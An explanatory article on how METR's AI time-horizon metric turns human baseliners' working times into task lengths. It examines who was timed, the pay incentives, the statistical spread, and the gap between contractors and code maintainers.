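# Whose working time sets the length of a task in AI capability measurement

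## How does a person's working time become a measure of AI capability?

Evaluators often express an AI system's capability as a length of time. The best-known figures of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a "time horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning that the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours to finish. The "task length" is the human working time that METR assigns to a task and uses to rate its difficulty.

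In a January note on the limits of the time horizon metric, METR (2026) described an AI system's horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace at a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it or can keep working on its own. AI agents (systems that act over many steps with tools such as a command line) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise, and they need to look up less.

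### Why human time

Evaluators usually track progress in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how many a system gets right. As developers improve their systems, scores approach the maximum, and evaluators then need a harder test whose scores can't be compared directly with those on the old one. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview by Filan, METR researcher David Rein said that before METR's work, people who wanted to follow progress over many years had to judge by eye how much harder the newer benchmarks were. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person puts them all on the same scale, from a 2010s language puzzle that takes a few seconds to a difficult programming job that takes hours.

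*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, credits the idea to Richard Ngo, who proposed in 2023 to describe general AI by the length of time over which it could outperform human experts.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also gives a reason to expect tasks that take people longer to be harder for AI agents, which seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The data fitted this expectation fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all the models they tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks.

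Filan objected that the scale can give two tasks the same length even when far fewer people can do one of them. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so, perhaps, does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer science questions that very few people can answer, yet they fail at errands that most people manage, so a scale based on how rare a skill is would miss much of what they lack. He offered the number of actions a task requires as a rough intuition for what METR wants to measure, but granted that this is hard to pin down. A task length is therefore only meaningful for people who already have the relevant skill, and someone has to decide who those people are.

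A long task also has to be one piece of work. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The tasks

METR's original task suite, TH1, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours. In one, a language model's internal table of word representations has been scrambled, and the worker must restore as much of the model's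 performance as possible. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contributed 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these so it could also place early, weak models such as GPT-2 on the scale.

Kwa and colleagues give these examples of what the lengths mean in practice:

| Task length | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
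| 9 minutes | Find and repair a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Infer from examples how one data format maps onto another, and write a script that converts it |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code for a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks with TH1.1, roughly doubling the number that take eight hours or more. By May the best models had also exceeded what this suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks, called TH2, in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update the same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

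### From timed attempts to a task length

METR asks several people to attempt a task and records how long each takes. Each recorded attempt is a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner, usually a paid outside contractor with experience in the field. On HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. For the one-step SWAA tasks, METR timed its own staff through a purpose-built web page, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much to time a two-second task accurately. The first suite drew on more than 800 baselines and 2,529 hours of work, but each task typically had few baselines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, put the typical number at about four in their independent reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

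A scoring program then decides which attempts succeeded. METR leaves out the failures and uses the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task length. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If three people finish a task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task length is 60 minutes. The arithmetic mean would be about 87. If the slowest person took 540 minutes instead of 180, the geometric mean would rise to about 87 minutes, while the arithmetic mean would rise to about 207, more than three times as long as either of the other two people took.

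The geometric mean suits working times because they tend to differ by multiples. One person may take three times as long as another, whether the task is short or long. Since times can't fall below zero, the slow attempts spread far out while the fast ones bunch together. Statisticians call such a distribution log-normal because the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back, and for log-normal times it estimates the median, the time that half of all successful workers would beat. Kwa and colleagues found that baseline times are roughly log-normal and that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the arithmetic mean does. In its January note, METR estimated that switching to arithmetic means would change the averages by about 25%.

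RE-Bench is an exception because its eight-hour task length was set by design. Its baseliners were told to score as high as they could in eight hours. METR used their attempts to set the pass mark, which is the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. The result for each system is a list of task lengths with a success rate beside each one. Success rates are high on short tasks and fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to them:

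p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the predicted probability that the system succeeds at the task.
- t is the task length, which comes from the human attempts.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β is the slope, a positive number that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

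When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, so β(log h − log t) is zero and the predicted success rate is σ(0) = 1/2. This makes h the 50% horizon whatever the slope β. With natural logarithms, the formula can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so task length matters only relative to the horizon. For example, if a system has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, its predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, on a 30-minute task and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1.

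METR fits h and β separately for each AI system, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. To give less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the suite, it groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates to find the doubling time, which was about 131 days for models since 2023 on the January suite.

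Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

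Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of human time, although the formula assumes it does. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

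The method takes its mathematics from item response theory, the standard statistical treatment of exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same table of right and wrong answers. Neither estimate has a natural unit. METR instead sets a task's difficulty by timing people on it, so it can state an AI's ability in hours. Any peculiarity in the human times therefore affects the result.

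### Whose time, and how obtained

Much of the difference between workers on a software task comes from context, which Kwa and colleagues use to mean information that experienced employees draw on but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Their example is a fault in a software package. Someone who has maintained the package for years may guess the cause from earlier faults, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally talented newcomer has to work all of this out or do without it.

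Three kinds of worker could supply the time for such a task. An outside contractor has general professional skill but is new to the project. A domain expert has deep knowledge of a field, such as cryptography or training language models, but not necessarily of the project. A maintainer regularly works on the codebase and decides which changes enter it. The contractor is a low-context worker, as is a domain expert from outside the project, while the maintainer is a high-context worker. METR defines the horizon in terms of "human expert" time, but advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

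A task's time can also be either measured or estimated. A measured time comes from timed attempts. METR's standard practice is to average only the attempts that succeeded, which gives a successful-only time. An estimated time is someone's judgement, used when there is no valid timed attempt. Nguyen and Fithian count estimated times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1.

The formula includes none of these distinctions. Kwa and colleagues write t with a single subscript, for the task, and no symbol stands for the person who did it, although t depends on both. Rein's own example of a middling task, a short script to process a small data file, takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. If METR had timed people who needed twice as long on every task, every t and every fitted h would double, even with identical AI runs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon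 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the analysis treats each human time as precisely known.

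## Who was timed, and how much do they differ from one another?

Outside contractors made most of the timed attempts at the tasks in METR's first suite. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The software engineers had more experience than the machine learning and security specialists.

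To time its tasks, METR looks for people whom one would naturally expect to do them and who have reasonable expertise in the field. Rein told Filan that people picked at random would give uninteresting times because they don't do this kind of work. A task's length should therefore reflect how long a competent practitioner takes, rather than an average person or the best engineer available.

Of the roughly 800 attempts in the first suite, METR's own staff made 249 on the one-step SWAA tasks, and 236 succeeded. Contractors made the other 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. SWAA tasks take seconds, so the contractors' attempts account for almost all of the 2,529 hours, or about four and a half hours each. Kwa and colleagues count 148 of 169 tasks as having baselines, though elsewhere they put the whole suite at 170. They relied on researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks without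 baselines, all in HCAST.

In an appendix to the same paper, Kwa and colleagues give a different total of roughly 460 attempts and attribute all 286 successes to HCAST. The paper's other, larger total may include RE-Bench attempts, which had no target score and so could not succeed or fail in the same sense, but Kwa and colleagues don't reconcile the two. Contractors succeeded in 62% of attempts by the appendix's total and 51% by the larger one. The choice of total doesn't affect the task lengths, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If all 286 successes belong to HCAST, its 76 tasks with baselines had just under four successes each on average, consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's figure of about four.

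### Recruitment, pay and supervision

According to the 2025 paper by Rein and colleagues that introduced HCAST, METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The baseliners typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from a top-100 university. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, an average of about four each. Witkin quotes the paper at length in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by the AI news outlet Transformer.

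The contractors worked on Vivaria, an open-source platform for testing AI agents, and generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible, recorded their screens and audio, and reviewed the recordings by hand to catch cheating. It also discarded attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

According to Witkin, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work in a study that measures how long work takes. Only one person per task can win the speed bonus, so he thinks the typical baseliner still gained by taking longer.

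Suppose a contractor earns $80 an hour and the average time on a task is two hours, which makes the completion bonus $80. Someone with no chance of being fastest earns $240 by finishing in two hours and $320 by finishing in three. The slower pace earns more on that task but less per hour, about $107 instead of $120, because the completion bonus stays the same however long the work takes. Dragging a task out therefore only makes sense for someone who has no other work to move on to. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors were tempted to abandon difficult tasks early for others with better expected earnings, which suggests that they usually did have other work available. Hourly pay may still have slowed some people down, but measuring by how much would require timing similar people under a different pay scheme.

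Witkin also considers the sample too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans". Because one person often did several tasks, the times aren't independent, and he concludes that nobody could calculate proper confidence intervals from them. But a statistician who knows which attempts came from which person can allow for that. The bias from recruiting through one organisation's contacts is harder to correct, since no calculation can supply the times of people METR never approached. However, it isn't obvious that this bias makes the times too long, as Witkin believes they are. METR employees' acquaintances, most of them from leading universities, probably work faster than the profession as a whole.

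### Different people at different points on the scale

No single group of people was timed on the whole range of task lengths. METR's employees did the one-step SWAA tasks, making four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in-the-blank question. The clock started after the employee had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped five that more than one person got wrong.

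The HCAST times come from contractors and include the time they spent reading the instructions. Each contractor worked towards a target score, which METR also uses as the pass mark for AI agents.

RE-Bench drew on the same pool of contractors, with the same incentives. All its tasks count as eight hours, so the contractors' ability affects only the pass mark, which is their average score. More able contractors would have scored higher, so fewer AI attempts would have passed and AI horizons would have come out lower. More able contractors on HCAST would also have lowered AI horizons, because they would have finished sooner and so shortened the task lengths.

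RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. The exact pass mark made little difference at first, because most early models failed nearly every RE-Bench task regardless. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 passed in about 40% of its attempts, so a somewhat lower or higher pass mark could change its result.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how much AI tools can raise a person's score. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, which is also the aim of one RE-Bench task. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Both models are much newer than anything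 the original RE-Bench baseliners could have used, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to them. But when people may use AI, what they can do in eight hours depends on the tools available at the time, so a pass mark from 2024 reflects what experts could do with 2024 tools.

Few of the longest tasks have timed human attempts. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes eight hours as the practical cut-off for most attempts. An ordinary attempt is therefore too short to time a 20-hour task, even if the person would eventually have finished it. In the suite released in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

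| Part of the scale | Who supplied the human standard | What the rating contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds (SWAA) | METR employees | Time to read one question and answer it |
| 1 minute to about 8 hours (most of HCAST) | Outside contractors | Time to read the instructions, do the work and submit it |
| 8 hours (RE-Bench) | Contractors with access to AI tools | A fixed length, with a pass mark from the contractors' scores |
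| Mostly above 8 hours, with some shorter tasks | METR researchers and others who estimated the length | A judgement, with no valid timed success |

Kwa and colleagues note that AI success rates fall sharply from tasks under a minute to tasks over a minute. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 98% of SWAA and 25% of HCAST. The type of task also changes, from a single question to a small project, which probably explains much of the difference. But the workers and the timing rules change too. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suite has very few tasks in between that could show how much each change matters.

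### What baseliners did with their time

METR researchers watched the recordings of 50 baselines. Kwa and colleagues report that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore contain 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work.

Some of this overhead belongs in the measurement. A freelancer who receives a job has to read the brief, and a client pays for that time. Learning how to submit an answer on METR's platform does not belong, because the work that the task represents has no such step. The overhead matters much less as tasks get longer. Five minutes of reading makes up half of a ten-minute task but only about 1% of an eight-hour one. The overhead therefore inflates the horizons of older models more than those of recent ones. Claude 3 Opus, with a horizon of about six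 minutes, is among the most affected.

The overhead might also contribute to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, but only if it varies from task to task. If every task carried the same four minutes of reading, tasks rated at 5 and 10 minutes would contain one and six minutes of real work, and AI difficulty should rise steeply between them. If instead some tasks have longer instructions than others, their ratings can differ even when the work is equally hard, which would make human time a poor guide to difficulty in this range. The span of 25% to 75% at least shows that the overhead was far from constant.

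The recordings also showed people spending more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, although METR had designed the tasks to need little background. Kwa and colleagues give the example of port forwarding, a standard way of passing network traffic from one machine or connection to another. Witkin takes the review as strong evidence that METR's times are too long. Whether he is right depends on which worker one has in mind. The baseliner was slow compared with a network engineer who sets up port forwarding every week and would not have to look it up. But the time is realistic for most software engineers, who use it occasionally and would look it up at work too. Fifty recordings are also a small part of several hundred, and a person who knows one tool well may be slow with another.

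### Skill and context

A worker can be slow for lack of skill or for lack of context. Knowledge that most outside experts have, such as how port forwarding works, counts as skill, even if someone has to refresh their memory. Time spent learning to use METR's submission system is a third kind of delay, caused by the test itself.

Kwa and colleagues think the contractors METR timed are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the task lengths shorter than an average engineer's time. But the contractors also know far less about the work than an ordinary employee would, which makes the task lengths longer than an employee's time. Companies often spend weeks introducing a junior engineer to their code before the engineer contributes anything of value, whereas a contractor starts without that introduction and METR counts every minute.

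Whether context or skill affects working time more depends on the task. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another requires no knowledge of a project's history, so context gives nobody an advantage. Most of METR's tasks are meant to be like this, with everything necessary in the instructions. On real work inside an existing codebase, though, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Careful task design can remove much of the effect of context, but the time a task takes will still depend on the skill of the person doing it.

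METR says on its results page that its task lengths likely overestimate how long a human expert would take, because both the contractors and the AI agents have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their jobs. In its January note on the limits of the metric, METR adds that top engineers, such as those employed by AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. Both statements compare the contractors with people who have more context or skill. For an average engineer who is also new to the project, METR's task lengths are probably too short.

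### Matching people to tasks, and the spread that remains

METR's staff assign baseliners to tasks by hand, according to their expertise. Rein acknowledged to Filan that this can go wrong, since a person with the right background may never have used the one tool a task depends on. Kwa and colleagues also describe the matching as imperfect, because their baseliners' skills vary widely and the tasks require many different skills. In passages Witkin quotes, the HCAST paper mentions baseliners working on tasks only loosely related to their expertise.

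A good engineer who is poorly matched to a task can often learn the unfamiliar tool and then complete the task, and METR counts this as a success like any other. The time spent learning the tool is included in the human time and isn't distinguished from time spent on difficult work.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times on the same task moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons move in proportion to task lengths, so the spread must also be a factor of about 2.3. If this is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for log-normal times, about two thirds of successful workers on a task with a median time of one hour would take between 26 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes. The slowest sixth would take more than five times as long as the fastest sixth.

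METR's estimate that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than geometric means gives an independent check. For log-normal times, the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean in a large group is

e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. Setting this ratio to 1.25 gives σ ≈ 0.67, which is a spread of about 1.95 (e^0.67). In small groups the two averages lie closer together, and for n people the ratio becomes approximately e^((1 − 1/n)σ²/2). With four people per task, σ comes out at about 0.77 and the spread at about 2.2, close to ErnestScribbler's figure. This is only a rough calculation, since the number of people varies between tasks, but both routes lead to a little over twofold.

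With so few people per task, a spread of this size makes individual task lengths quite uncertain. The typical error in a geometric mean is the spread raised to the power 1/√n, which is a factor of about 1.5 for four people and a spread of 2.3. A task that METR rates at one hour could easily be a 40-minute or a 90-minute task for the pool the baseliners came from. Some of the variation comes from luck. The same engineer might spot a fault within ten minutes on one day and chase a false lead for an hour on another, and if each person attempts a task only once, nobody can tell luck from ability.

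Random errors largely cancel across a suite of well over a hundred tasks, but errors caused by a pattern in who did which task would not. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would be a sensible way to get the tasks finished. Faster workers would then have set the lengths of the long tasks, and slower workers those of the short ones. The long tasks would look too short relative to the others, and AI progress would look too slow. Testing this requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

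Witkin expects a bias in the other direction. In his view, METR's pool has too few true specialists, and they would make the biggest difference on long tasks. Nobody can do a one-minute task much faster than one minute, but someone with exactly the right experience might finish a task rated at eight hours in a fraction of that time. If specialists had been timed on every task, the long tasks would have shorter ratings and AI progress would look slower.

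These two arguments are compatible, because METR could have sent its best contractors to the hardest tasks and those contractors could still have been much slower than a specialist. The effect on growth rates would then depend on whether the gap in speed between METR's baseliners and specialists widens or narrows as tasks get longer, which can't be inferred from the average experience of the whole pool.

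### Specialists in other fields

METR sought out security professionals, but some security tasks require knowledge that few people in that profession have. Rein described one to Filan that uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The worker has to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, which requires knowing the published attacks on MD5, choosing a suitable one and adapting it to the modified version. As far as Rein could remember, METR never obtained a baseline for this task and had to estimate its length. He said the task was demanding more because of the expertise it required than the number of steps. Someone who has carried out such attacks before might need very little time, while an excellent security engineer who hasn't would first have to study the literature. Even a timed length would therefore depend heavily on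 which of them METR hired.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to benchmarks outside software, including competition mathematics, self-driving cars and the use of ordinary websites and desktop programs. Rein told Filan that METR had put a lot of work into the lengths of its own tasks, but used quicker and less precise estimates for most of these other fields. The resulting horizons therefore compare AI systems mainly with rough estimates of how long people take, and only to a limited extent with the measured times of specialists working under controlled conditions.

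Who was timed hardly matters for the largest differences between fields. In March 2025, the best horizon on tasks that involve operating a computer through its normal interface was about 50 times shorter than in other fields. Even the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code is much smaller than that, so inaccurate human times are an unlikely explanation. Poor tools are a more likely explanation for at least some of the difference. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Who was timed matters more for smaller differences. If AI appeared to have twice as long a horizon in mathematics as in programming, hiring faster mathematicians or slower programmers could remove the whole gap.

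This problem affects growth rates within a field less. METR found doubling times from about three months on practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If every human time in a field were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow or shrink with task length would change it, and we can't rule out such errors when the estimates are rough.

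### Are the contractors good enough for long tasks?

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the baseliners, treating each person's attempt as if it were a run by an AI system. The resulting human horizon was about an hour and a half, rather than the roughly eight hours one might expect given that METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task.

If the people METR timed do fail half of all 90-minute tasks, they seem a poor standard for tasks of eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, would have eight times their horizon. One could conclude that METR's pool lacks people who can do long, difficult work, and that such people are busy in research or in jobs that pay much better than occasional contracting.

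METR considers the human figure artificially low, partly because of the pay scheme and partly because some baseliners had the wrong expertise. Rein also argued to Filan that a success is much more informative than a failure. People fail for many reasons that have little to do with a task's difficulty, such as boredom or technical faults, whereas a success proves that someone can do the task in the recorded time. By this reasoning, a weak pool gives METR fewer times for long tasks, but the times it does get are still valid.

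This answers part of the objection, because the people who drop out don't enter the average and so their weakness doesn't directly lengthen the task. But the rating then depends on one or two people, which is few given the twofold spread between workers. Someone who finishes a task also isn't necessarily the kind of person who would normally do it. A capable generalist may take seven hours on a task that a specialist would have finished in three.

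Rein expects the difficulty to grow. He told Filan that METR had fewer baselines for its longer tasks because those tasks need people with more specialised expertise, who cost more and still fail more often. He estimated that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. At $50 to $100 an hour, four attempts at an eight-hour task cost $1,600 to $3,200 before bonuses. Four attempts at a task lasting a working month (167 hours) would cost about $33,000 to $67,000, and all four might fail. The specialists critics would prefer would presumably charge more.

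Some evidence suggests that the scale remains informative above one hour. Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, AI difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. If the ratings of long tasks were mostly noise, difficulty would not rise with them in this way. But in the suite they analysed, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so at that length the pattern is better evidence for METR's estimates than for its contractors' times.

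## How much faster are people who already know the codebase?

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues directly compare contractors with maintainers on five issues that METR's staff had worked on as part of their jobs. An issue is a written request for a change, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. Whoever takes it on submits the new code as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. The issues came from an internal METR repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history), so the AI models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in their training data.

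Unlike most of METR's test tasks, these issues could depend heavily on context, so familiarity with the code could greatly affect how long they took.

METR had every solution graded by hand as if it were an ordinary pull request, whether it came from a maintainer, a contractor or an AI agent. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and a solution that scored 0.25 was not fit to merge. METR tried both contractors and maintainers as graders, and the maintainers were much more consistent. Their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors.

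One of the five issues had two parts, which makes six tasks:

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | – | – | – |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | – |
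| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. In total, the contractors needed 356 minutes for work that took the maintainers 35, or about ten times as long.

### How firm is the twelvefold gap?

Four pairs give only a rough estimate. If these four tasks were a random sample of METR's issues, a standard 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean would run from about 5 to about 29. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 also worked on a slightly different version of the task.

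Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by one or two slow contractors. ErnestScribbler puts the spread between people who do the same task at a factor of about 2.3. If maintainers and contractors were equally fast on average and differed only by that spread, a contractor would take at least 13.8 times as long as a maintainer in about one pair out of 80. In METR's experiment, this happened in three pairs out of four.

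The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, which suggests they were rounded. Rounding greatly affects the ratio for issue 1, where the maintainer's recorded time is only 5 minutes. If the maintainer really spent three minutes, the ratio would be 27 instead of 16, and if seven, it would be under 12. The extra time hardly changes, from 78 minutes to 74, so it is more reliable than the ratio.

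Issue 8 gives the smallest ratio, 5.7, which is probably too low. The contractor spent 113 minutes on it, but the result was not fit to merge, and a version that a maintainer would accept would presumably have taken longer. Without issue 8, the geometric mean rises to about 16, but every remaining pair involves a job that took the maintainer five minutes.

The comparison leaves out the largest task, the first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes but has no contractor time. Maintainers spent 290 minutes on the six tasks in total, and the four tasks with contractor times account for only 35 of those minutes, or 12%. The experiment therefore provides evidence about small jobs but almost none about the larger ones that take up most of a maintainer's day.

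### What familiarity saved

Issue 1 gives the clearest comparison because the contractor worked on the same task as the maintainer and earned full marks. The maintainer took five minutes, which is enough time to open the right file, make a change and check it, but leaves hardly any time to search. The contractor took 76 minutes longer to reach an equally good result.

Issue 11 was the simplest of the tasks for maintainers. It required simple comments in ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes, or under half a minute per file. The contractor took an hour and a half, or about nine minutes per file, and the solution still scored 0.75. Typing the comments would not take that long, so most of the difference must have gone on reading each file and working out what to write. Someone who already understands the code can comment on it from memory.

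On issue 8, the contractor's lack of familiarity with the codebase affected the quality of the work as well as the time. The job was harder to begin with, since the maintainer needed 20 minutes, and the contractor spent nearly two hours on it without producing a mergeable solution. A comparison of times alone leaves out this difference in quality.

The contractors lacked some general technical knowledge as well as knowledge of METR's project. Kwa and colleagues report that they often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase, and give two of their questions as examples, "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC (Data Version Control) is a publicly available tool for tracking data files and the steps that process them. Bootstrapping is a standard statistical method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the same data. A data scientist from another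 company might have known both without ever having seen METR's code, and would then probably have been faster than the contractors.

The gap of 12 therefore reflects both unfamiliarity with the project and an imperfect match between the contractor's skills and the task. METR can't separate the two effects with its data because it didn't time a contractor who used the same tools every day in a different project.

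### A multiplier or a fixed cost?

Contractors took longer than maintainers by a similar amount on all four tasks, between 64 and 93 minutes, with an average of 80. On issue 8, the maintainer took four times as long as on the other three, while the contractor took only about 40% longer than the contractor average on those three. This is what one would expect if newcomers spend a roughly fixed amount of time finding their way around the codebase and then work at close to a maintainer's speed.

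The distinction matters little for a five-minute job and a great deal for a long one:

| Maintainer's time | Outsider's time with a fixed 80 minutes extra | Outsider's time at 12 times the maintainer's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 1 hour |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 hours 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| 235 minutes (issue 9, part 1) | 5 hours 15 minutes | 47 hours |
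| 8 hours | 9 hours 20 minutes | 96 hours |

If unfamiliarity with the codebase adds a fixed amount of time, an outsider takes 17 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute job but only about 1.2 times as long on an eight-hour one. A contractor's attempt at the first part of issue 9 would have mostly settled whether the added time is fixed, since the two predictions for that part differ by a factor of nine.

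In the available data, the case for a fixed amount of extra time, rather than a multiplier, depends on issue 8, the only pair in which the maintainer took longer than five minutes. The contractor stopped at 113 minutes with a solution that could not be merged. Finishing it might have taken another ten minutes or another two hours. Two more hours would have brought the total close to the four hours that a multiplier of 12 predicts.

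SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public codebases, offers some independent support. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors without that preparation attempt six of the issues. The contractors took much longer than estimated on most of the short issues and about as long as estimated on the two longer ones. This is what we would expect if learning the code adds a fixed amount of time, though six issues is again a very small sample.

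Newcomers probably lose more time on longer jobs. An eight-hour job usually touches more of a codebase than a five-minute one, so a newcomer has more to learn before finishing it. Longer jobs also involve more decisions that require context hard to find in the code, such as which of two repairs the team would prefer. But the lost time probably grows more slowly than the job itself. If so, a twelvefold gap on five-minute jobs would overstate the gap on jobs that take a maintainer a day.

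### Which human time predicted AI success?

Kwa and colleagues ran three AI models on the same issues: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results varied greatly between tasks. The models consistently added a missing step that creates a folder in one stage of a data pipeline, but they failed in all 30 runs on issue 11, the one that took maintainers less than five minutes.

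Kwa and colleagues then compared these results with what they would expect from each model's record on METR's main suite. The models did worse than expected when task length was based on the maintainers' times, but their success rates were reasonably consistent with the earlier results when it was based on the contractors' times. The researchers concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of people with little context than to that of people with a lot.

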